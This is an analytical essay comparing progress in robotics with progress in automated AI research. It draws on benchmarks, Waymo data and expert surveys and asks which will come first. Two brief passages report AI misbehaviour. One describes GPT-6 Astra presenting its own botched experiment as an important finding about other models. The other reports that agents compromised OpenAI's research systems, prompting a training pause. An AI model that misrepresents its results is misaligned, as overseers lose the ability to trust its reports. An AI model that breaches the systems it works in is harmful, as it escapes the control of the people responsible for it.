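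Whole jobs are much harder than single tasks. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, in which nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and offices. In a version where the models controlled free-floating grippers, Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the models finished any job when controlling a robot with a torso and two arms. A model that can make a drink with floating grippers presumably knows how to make the drink, so its failure with the arms must come from controlling the body. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) also found that success fell as the robots had more joints, and none of the three leading models it tested completed any of its 25 realistic tasks.

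### A robot that learned from people's movements

Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, in which its humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials, used a very different kind of AI. People use a phone app or wearable cameras to record themselves doing everyday things, and Figure collects the recordings in a dataset called Index. It first trained a robot foundation model, Helix 2.5, on these recordings. In this stage, called pretraining, the network learns in general how people move and what objects do when handled. Figure then trained the model to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds, using data from places other than the 30 homes.

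To find out how much the pretraining helped, Figure trained a second network of the same design on the same chore data, but without pretraining. It succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, at no more than a minute each, or fold each towel in three minutes with its corners almost together. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the chore data.

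*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials, and that no chore made up more than 1.9 per cent of the pretraining data. The network may still have had many hours of bed-making to learn from, because the dataset is very large. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, and 1.9 per cent of that would be roughly 960 hours a day.

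Figure built its previous model on one trained on pictures and text, but it trained Helix 2.5 from scratch using only the Index recordings. There is no sign that Helix 2.5 could do a desk job, but it succeeded in unfamiliar homes more than half the time. That counts against a strong version of premise 1, in which any physical work in a new place requires general intelligence.

It is much weaker evidence against the version about plumbing. Helix 2.5 was tested in new homes, but on chores it had already trained on, and a folded towel looks much the same in every house. Someone who does housework also has to get red wine out of a carpet, notice that the milk has gone off, and decide whether a scrap of paper on the floor is rubbish. Helix 2.5 would need more training for each new chore, and nobody can collect training data for a fault before knowing what it is.

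Other robots have learned skills that seemed to need much better hands. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both from demonstrations, using only cameras. This counts against Brooks's view that dexterity depends on touch. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, notes that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and that the company did not show it opening any other locks. The average success rate across the challenges was about 52 per cent.

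RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, allows a direct comparison between language models and specialised robot models. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well at tasks that require some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models were better at precision and worse at tasks that depended on meaning. Neuropsychologists treat such a pattern in patients as evidence of two separate abilities. The evidence is weaker here because engineers trained the two kinds of model on different things, and a single model trained on both might do well at both kinds of task.

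### From one success to thousands

A robot plumber that succeeded 56 per cent of the time would often cause floods. Suppose a repair has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete only 36 per cent of repairs, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 82 per cent. To complete 99 per cent, a robot would need to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time. Human plumbers aren't that accurate, but they notice and fix most of their mistakes. A robot that could do the same wouldn't need to be that accurate either.

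Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026 by how close robots were to doing them reliably. Picking varied items in a warehouse was one of only two tasks in the top category, with success rates above 99 per cent. Warehouse robots can be this reliable because a company can design the building around them. Navigation was also well advanced because it requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. Robots had also folded laundry and tidied bedrooms in tests, including in some unfamiliar homes.

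Cooking simple meals and assembling flat-pack furniture were in the lowest category. In the best furniture demonstration, the robot held the planks and a person put in all the screws. The task most like plumbing was connecting cables inside a computer case, where there is little room to work and it is hard to see, and no robot had attempted the whole job.

Proving that a robot is reliable takes far more trials than showing that it can do a task once. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. Understanding Robots reports that a start-up took a day and a half to run 160 trials of two language models with six real robots. At that speed, 3,000 trials of one task would take four weeks.

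Even on questions people find easy, AI models are less consistent than a single attempt suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions. The five best models got between 96 and 98 per cent right on one try. When a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86 per cent.

Long trials also expose robots to situations that the engineers never considered. The robot maker Agibot ran six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, and they completed 1,730 tasks. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* reports that the cleaning robot came across a full bin on its route, wandered out of the shop and did not find its way back. A person would have solved this ordinary problem by moving the bin or walking round it.

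#### Simulated and real robots

Most tests of language models with robots take place in simulation, because trials are cheap and nothing breaks. Simulations are least reliable when fingers touch cloth or one part slides into another, which is also where the models do worst. So a real robot might do better or worse with the laundry than Artificial Analysis's simulated one. Real environments also contain things that nobody thinks to simulate. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot that could cross almost any floor but failed on one very rough carpet.

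Many simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. Wang and colleagues tested models with and without this pause on 54 tasks, many of which involved moving objects. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks with the pause and 17 without it, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 with it and 5 without it. Delays matter less for plumbing than for catching a ball, because most pipes stay still while the model computes.

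#### Who runs the test

Figure chose the chores, rules and homes for its own test. It compared its two networks blind, which guards against one kind of bias, and the comparison is good evidence that the pretraining helped. The 56 per cent is harder to interpret, because other chores or homes might have produced a very different result. Understanding Robots says there is almost no independent testing of the leading American companies' robot models.

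One independent platform, RoboChallenge, tests models on real robots with 30 everyday tasks. The best model in January 2026 succeeded 50 per cent of the time, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Independent tests have weaknesses too. Astra could have lost its first place on RoboDojo if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished on another leaderboard, which relies on volunteers to compare models.

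### Is physical skill a separate ability?

The failures could mean that physical skill doesn't come with general intelligence. They could also mean that language models already have most of the intelligence they need for physical tasks, but are held back by poor vision and clumsy controls. If physical skill is separate, someone could build a good robot plumber before an AI that can do AI research, or the reverse. If vision and controls are the problem, capable robots could follow very soon after AGI.

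An AI model's performance on a physical task depends partly on the software it uses to control the robot. The testing group Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. When Robocurve gave the same model software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small number, but an improvement that large would be unlikely to happen by luck.

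The models also have trouble with visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* traced 73 per cent of their wrong answers to it, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers at Anthropic, describes an older Claude model walking a robot dog around an office with a crosshair drawn on its camera view. The model noticed a small bin, reasoned that it was safely to the left of the crosshair, and walked the dog into it.

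The same team gave models a pointer that they could move over the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. This raised the best model's success rate with a simulated arm from 6 to 32 per cent. Letting the models think for longer made little difference to most of them, which suggests that planning was not the main obstacle.

*FlowBench* (2026) complicates this explanation. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about where things are in real scenes. Its lead was largest on questions that depended on a distance, where it scored 86 per cent and people scored 71. People did better than the models on simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so these comparisons are rough. Still, a model can apparently judge distances well enough to answer questions about them but be unable to put a plate in a rack.

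Wang and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. They had GPT-6 Astra retry the steps it had failed, this time letting it look up the exact position of every object, as if it had perfect eyesight. On steps that needed only rough accuracy, such as getting something into a container, it succeeded in 34 per cent of retries, compared with 14 per cent without the extra information. The information made little difference on precise steps such as fitting parts together, the sort of work that plumbing involves, where the model succeeded in 21 per cent of retries with it and 19 per cent without.

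Practice helped more. When Astra could return to an earlier point and retry without limit, it recovered from 36 per cent of its failures at precise steps. This looks more like a craft skill than reasoning, since people also learn to fit parts together by trial and error. But some mistakes in real work can't be undone, such as when a plumber snaps an old fitting.

General intelligence seems to help most when the task is new. Berman and colleagues let language models supervise a specialised robot model, accepting or overruling each movement it proposed. On familiar kitchen tasks, the robot model did better alone than under any language model's supervision. On three new tasks that the robot model could not do at all, the stronger language models sometimes succeeded. This fits a modest version of premise 1, in which routine movements need only training and general intelligence is needed for unfamiliar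 situations.

An AI that lacks a physical skill might also know how to train another network to perform it. In Wang and colleagues' simulated football match, the agents had to control two humanoids joint by joint. When they had a graphics processor and training software, most trained a separate network to do the running, and 3 of 12 attempts won. Without these tools, they wrote the movements by hand, and none of 12 attempts won. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a network it had trained and lost 3–13 with its own handwritten code. The instructions for the version with the training tools included an example of how to train a network, so the agents did not have to think of the idea.

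This is a more promising route to robot plumbers than waiting for language models to become dexterous, and it supports Binder's view even if physical skill is a separate ability. It depends on having somewhere to practise. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI programming to test environments that developers can copy, reset and run in parallel by the thousand, and argues that physical robots have no such advantage. A simulated football pitch offers this advantage because its rules are known and a failed attempt has almost no consequences, but corroded pipes are still hard to simulate.

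## Machines already at work: driverless cars, humanoid robots and AI research agents

The record of machines in daily use is a natural test of premise 1, because these machines run into things that the maker of a benchmark wouldn't think to include. A driverless car has to deal with whatever traffic it meets, and a household robot may trip over something a family left on the stairs. The longest record is in driving.

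### Driverless cars

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that takes too much judgement for programmers to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person behind the wheel in case of trouble. Elon Musk came closer to premise 1 in July 2021, after Tesla had missed several of his deadlines. He wrote that self-driving that works everywhere "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", and admitted that he hadn't expected it to be so hard. He didn't go as far as saying that driving requires general intelligence, a view that MIRI attributed to a hypothetical researcher of the 1960s.

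Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it offered them in 13 metropolitan areas, three of which had launched on the same day, as Herger reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). The following month it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

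The most detailed figures come from California's regulator, and Hubbard (2026) reports those for July to September in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Its cars had 201 collisions during the quarter, or 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however slight. Waymo's own researchers studied an earlier 56.7 million miles of its driving and found 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than with human drivers in the same cities.

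Driverless cars still get help from people. When the software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path without taking over the steering. Waymo's cars stopped for this help 161,824 times in the quarter, which is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. At that rate, a car driven as far as the average American drives would need help more than once a week. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although collisions per mile fell by about 40 per cent. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but making a driverless car safe may be easier than making it drive without human help.

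This much help takes little staff time. A car averaging 20 miles an hour needs to stop for help about once every ten hours, and if each stop took two minutes of someone's time, one person could look after 300 cars. But cars tend to need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and it says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Some cars, however, first sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker, an option human drivers didn't have. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came slowly, cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

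#### Was driving narrower than it looked?

Waymo's cars can drive in open traffic but can't do much else, so that kind of driving doesn't require general human-level intelligence. In Atlanta, the company has paid delivery drivers to shut car doors that passengers left open, because the cars can't do it themselves.

A believer in premise 1 can answer that driving, like chess, turned out to be narrower than it looked. A driver chooses among very few movements and mostly tries not to touch anything. Waymo maps each city before it offers rides there, so its cars know the setting in advance, though not the events. It can also rehearse rare events in simulation, which reproduces the behavior of cars much more accurately than that of cloth. And a car that can't work out what to do can usually slow down and stop, whereas a robot plumber that closes the stopcock and stops leaves the family without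 water.

These differences are real, and I would not call the answer an evasion if someone gave it before the machine succeeded. But if people gave it after every success, premise 1 would be impossible to refute, because they would call any job that a machine mastered narrow. We can keep the premise testable by naming a job now, such as repairing the plumbing in a house that nobody has mapped, with no remote helper. That job has almost none of the features that made driving easier. If a robot could do it and still couldn't learn another trade, premise 1 would be false.

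Strictly speaking, Musk's version of the claim has not been disproved either, because he was writing about driving everywhere and Waymo drives only where it has maps. But it looks weaker than it did in 2021. Waymo can now start service in three cities on one day, so it is no longer treating each new city as a research problem.

### Humanoids in factories and homes

Figure, whose humanoids tidied up in 30 unfamiliar homes, gave its robots a far more predictable job at a BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over eleven months ending in 2025, they took sheet-metal parts from a rack and set them on a fixture for welding, three parts to a car, each within 5 millimetres of its correct position. The company says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly what one person works in seven or eight months. Figure aimed for them to place more than 99 per cent of the parts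 correctly in every shift, without anybody stepping in.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz. A humanoid robot running DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models picked and packed car parts on production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. At one part a minute, it would make a mistake about every 25 minutes, so somebody would have to stay close by.

Neither job is an unpredictable physical task or entirely new for machines. General Motors put a fixed robot arm to work on hot metal castings in 1961. A humanoid's advantage is that the factory doesn't have to rebuild the line around it. These deployments provide almost no evidence about whether repair needs general intelligence. They are more relevant to premise 3, because about half of the manual work in Binder's robot economy happens in factories, and a robot that can take a person's place at an existing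 workstation would speed up the early years of an industrial explosion.

Homes are harder for humanoid robots to work in. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a soft-bodied household humanoid that costs $20,000. If the owner wants a chore that Neo hasn't learned, a 1X employee can put on a headset and steer the robot through it, at a time the owner agrees to. Joanna Stern, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, tried the robot before its launch, and a person steered it through every chore she saw. It took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

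Teleoperation is a sensible way to sell a robot before it is ready, and the recordings help train the next version. It also makes robots' progress easy to misjudge, since a family might never learn that a person in another country was doing the work.

Robot bodies are getting cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, or nearly half each year. The average fell partly because people bought different robots. In 2023 Unitree was selling a full-sized machine for around $90,000. A year later it released the G1, which is about as tall as a seven-year-old child and started at $16,000. The same robot did not become 72 per cent cheaper, and a machine with the strength and hands for plumbing would cost more than a G1.

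Even so, prices like these undercut one argument that human-level robots could arrive without explosive growth, which is that each body would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The G1 already costs well under the $30,000 that Binder assumes, but it lacks the ability to do the work. Laurente-Ticong describes how Artificial Analysis simulated a G1 and found that no language model could get any laundry into the machine.

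### How long adoption takes

Brooks has argued for years that people who see a working prototype greatly underestimate how long it will take to change anything. In a 2017 essay on bad predictions about AI, he attributed much of the delay to the cost of hardware, since owners keep expensive machinery until it wears out. He has often found decades-old equipment in factories, including controllers whose programs still imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s.

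Driving is one of his best examples. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich steered itself along 20 kilometres of empty motorway at about 90 kilometres an hour. The public couldn't ride in a car without a driver until 33 years later, and six years after that, most Americans still couldn't order one. If household robots followed the same timetable, life would stay ordinary for a generation after the first one fixed a leak unaided.

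But most of those 33 years were spent making the technology work, and adoption only started in 2020. A van that could follow lane markings on an empty road was far from ready to work as a taxi. The comparison is fair for a robot that can do a chore in a demonstration video, but mobile human-level AI would by definition be past that stage. Its adoption would look more like Waymo's last six years than the whole period since 1987.

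AI labour may also spread faster than machinery did, since users can adopt new software without waiting for the old to wear out. Epoch AI has estimated that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though that is an upper bound and assumes they run on cheap models. It has also found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did (both reports are summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Once a few million robots were in people's homes, their maker could teach them all a new skill overnight.

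Adoption can also be sudden for a single task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested whether AI could do the regular work of Epoch AI's staff. They had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly handed the job over. A model saves little time while its charts need correcting, but once they no longer do, there is little reason to delay using it.

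This is a good reply to Brooks about desk work. For physical work, it holds only after somebody has built the robots' bodies, so his point about hardware still applies there. If both are right, the difference in speed favours the order Yudkowsky expected, with the explosion in software first.

### Agents that do AI research

Premise 2 requires machines that are good at AI research, and companies now measure how close their systems are to this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their AI agents did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 working days for every one worked by a person.

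OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report published in November, estimates that agents working unaided finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that researchers also delegate different tasks as the tools improve, which may account for some of the increase.

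The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. Broadly, agents did best at watching or explaining something and worst at building something that other systems would depend on.

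People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people.

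Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are a useful check because Epoch doesn't sell a model. In October the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and her co-authors warn that this doesn't mean the work is two-thirds of the way to automation, since an editor would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

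In November Epoch published results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the full standard on any task, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt. The standard is demanding, and many employees presumably fall short of it on some days, but it is the relevant one for deciding whether a company can leave the work to a machine.

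### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that no model could do a day's work to Epoch's satisfaction or load a washing machine. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, guiding the approach at first but falling behind the model near the end. The proof filled 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

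Moravec would have recognised the contrast with the laundry, though he might not have expected so wide a gap. But the models' weak results at Epoch suggest we shouldn't assume that abstract work is easy for AI and physical work is hard. Designing a clear chart or choosing a worthwhile experiment is abstract too. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for the design of an experiment or a soldered joint behind a bath.

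The proof rules out one reason for doubting premise 2, the idea that machines can only rearrange what people have already worked out. It doesn't show by itself that AI can improve AI, because someone who can prove a theorem about primes may not know which training method to try next.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same gap on a smaller scale. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model produced complete drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car. A person would still have to assemble the car. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers intellectual tasks done on a computer and excludes the physical world.

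### Two tracks side by side

These figures show how quickly each kind of work has been changing. They measure different things, so only the direction and rough speed are comparable. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the scores for the freelance projects, which come from a test that checks whether a client would accept the result. The simulated robot's figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

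| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours, finished by agents alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Freelance computer projects done to a professional standard | 2.5% (best agent at the test's release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Score of Claude Fable with a simulated two-armed robot | 27.6% (version 5.1) | 64.9% (version 5.2) |
| Waymo rides in California | about 1.02 million (September 2025) | 1.53 million (September 2026) |
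| Waymo stops for remote help, per 1,000 miles | 4.9 (April to June 2026) | 4.9 (July to September 2026) |

Performance on all the tasks done inside a computer has at least doubled, including control of a simulated robot. Driverless cars have improved more slowly, or at least their owners have expanded their use more slowly. Fable's jump in robot control also took it past most of the AI systems that companies build specially for robots, so physical machines could catch up with software faster than the history of driverless cars suggests. But that result came from a simulation, where a robot can't cause real damage and doesn't need insurance.

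The public could ride in a driverless car in 2020, and by 2026 AI agents were doing a good part of the routine work in a leading laboratory. No robot can yet do whatever job it is given. The cars came first, but they can't learn other jobs, so their early arrival counts against premise 1 only for driving. Among machines with anything like general ability, those without bodies are well ahead. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both leaned towards this order when it was much less obvious.

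OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and if that starts an intelligence explosion, robots will have contributed little, except perhaps in the factories that make chips and servers. That order of events would count against the view that robots will cause an intelligence explosion.

It is still quite possible that capable robots and automated AI research will arrive at about the same time. If AI research led by two or three years, or even eight, both would arrive within a ten-year limit. The record makes it less likely that capable robots will come first by more than ten years. For that to happen, the automation of AI research would have to stall soon and stay stalled while engineers solved the problems of hands, touch and reliability.

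### Is this already an intelligence explosion?

Part of the loop in which AI improves AI already exists. According to Infobae, the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

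A survey at OpenAI suggests an effect of similar size. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best programming agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The match with METR's figure is probably a coincidence, since the question was hypothetical, the company was different, and more productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same amount, but the survey is at least some evidence that 1.7 is plausible.

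InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for self-improvement in the company's safety rules. In the April 2025 version of those rules, a "high" model helps about as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "critical", is much closer to an intelligence explosion and requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is far below that fivefold pace, though its baseline is slightly later.

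AI models have improved less dramatically than the use of agents has grown. Each OpenAI researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. Yet on OpenAI's version of an index of AI capabilities, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024 (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The two periods overlap, and models released in the autumn owe little to agents that people began using heavily in the summer, so faster gains may still appear in the index.

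The agents may also be speeding up the parts of research that weren't holding it back. OpenAI says that as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power may also become one. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what its agents write. Several researchers complained that agents lack taste and that their work needs close checking before anyone can build on it.

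People can also interrupt the loop. After agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. This was a small instance of deliberate prevention, which Chalmers listed among the things that could block an intelligence explosion. Prevention is difficult, however, because researchers can use the freed computing power for other models. When OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models in August, their share of computing power fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved other models onto the spare chips and made up about 85 per cent of the difference.

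The evidence is consistent with a feedback loop that is running but still depends on people at every step. I don't think it is an intelligence explosion yet, because progress hasn't reached runaway speed and the systems aren't generally better than humans. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they also might not.

A single measurement of speed isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. If a tool gave every researcher a one-time 1.7-fold increase in productivity, progress would be faster but steady. An explosion would require the multiple to keep growing because each better model made the next one easier to build. In the growth equation, the cases that speed up and those that slow down differ by only a few months at the second doubling. If METR measured again at Anthropic in a year and found a multiple of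 three or four, with people supplying fewer of the ideas, that would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than any so far.

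## Expert surveys and forecasts of which comes first

Hans Moravec, who described the paradox about easy and hard skills, also forecast when robots would overcome it. In his 2008 update of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he expected person-sized robots with roughly the mind of a lizard by 2010. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Next would come robots with the mind of a mouse, which could learn from their mistakes, and then robots with the mind of a monkey, which could rehearse a job in simulation before trying it. By 2040 there would be "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". He expected companies to reach this point gradually, selling each generation of robots before they could build the next.

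Moravec based the dates on computing power. The image-processing tissue in a human retina weighs about 0.02 grams, and he estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the same work. The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. A home computer in 2008 had about a ten-thousandth of that power, and he thought the gap would close in 20 or 30 years. He estimated that matching a lizard's mind would take only twice the power of the home computer.

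The lizard stage that Moravec predicted is at least 16 years late. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home went on sale within a few years, as he also predicted, but they can't dust or take out the rubbish. He thought customers would want a robot to work for six months without a problem, but in 2026 Figure's humanoids failed 44 per cent of their trials on three chores.

A lack of computing power no longer explains the delay. A single modern AI chip does more simple operations per second than Moravec thought were needed to match the brain, although he counted instructions, which are not quite the same. He wrote that if robots still couldn't master some skills once computers were that powerful, brains might have a fundamental ability that computers lack. But the robots may only have needed good hands and more training. Moravec thought existing robot arms were adequate for manual work, which Brooks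 would dispute.

His bigger mistake was to expect abilities to arrive in a single sequence, with human reasoning last. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably do the chores he expected of robots with lizard-level intelligence. So his forecast is no longer a good reason to expect household robots to improve steadily for decades before human-level AI arrives.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

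The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, or 21 per cent of the researchers invited. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

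Some respondents estimated the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence". This exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the arrival of "full automation of labor", the point at which engineers could build machines to do any job at a higher standard and a lower cost than people. Both groups were told to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance:

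| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. They mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the people asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do.

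The second difference seems more important. "Every task" probably makes people think of typical tasks, whereas someone who has just named the hardest job they can think of will be thinking of that job. The answers about single tasks support this. Respondents expected AI to be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, three years after they expected machines to beat people at everything. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found that researchers expected the last few tasks to take a long time. Their median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50.

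If the extra decades were due to physical work, that would matter for the claim about robots. In a preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. This is unlikely to be the main reason, given the jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and skilled health care (56), followed by management and the arts. Construction and repair were not in the top five, so the AI researchers surveyed seem to have expected jobs like their own to be automated later than those trades.

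The format of the question also has a large effect on the forecasts. Some respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, while others were given a year and asked for a probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Averaging gives considerable weight to sceptics. If a fifth of respondents thought something would never happen, the average could not reach 50 per cent until the others averaged 62.5 per cent. Because of all these effects, a date such as 2047 is at best a rough indication of opinion.

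### Wiring a house

The 2023 survey included one task close to the robot plumber's. A machine would have to install the electrical wiring in a new home, with the information an electrician would get and no further help. Respondents expected this to be feasible in 17 years, or about 2040. They expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in less than ten years. Wiring a new house is easier than repairing the wiring in an old one, because the walls are usually still open and nobody has to work out what an earlier electrician did.

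They thought mental work at the highest level would take longer: 19 years for researching and writing a good machine-learning paper, 22 for regularly proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 for solving the famous open problem. They expected a robot electrician about ten years before an AI that could solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. No robot can wire a house, but the proof came three years after the survey. It had some human guidance, which the survey ruled out, but 27 years was still far too long.

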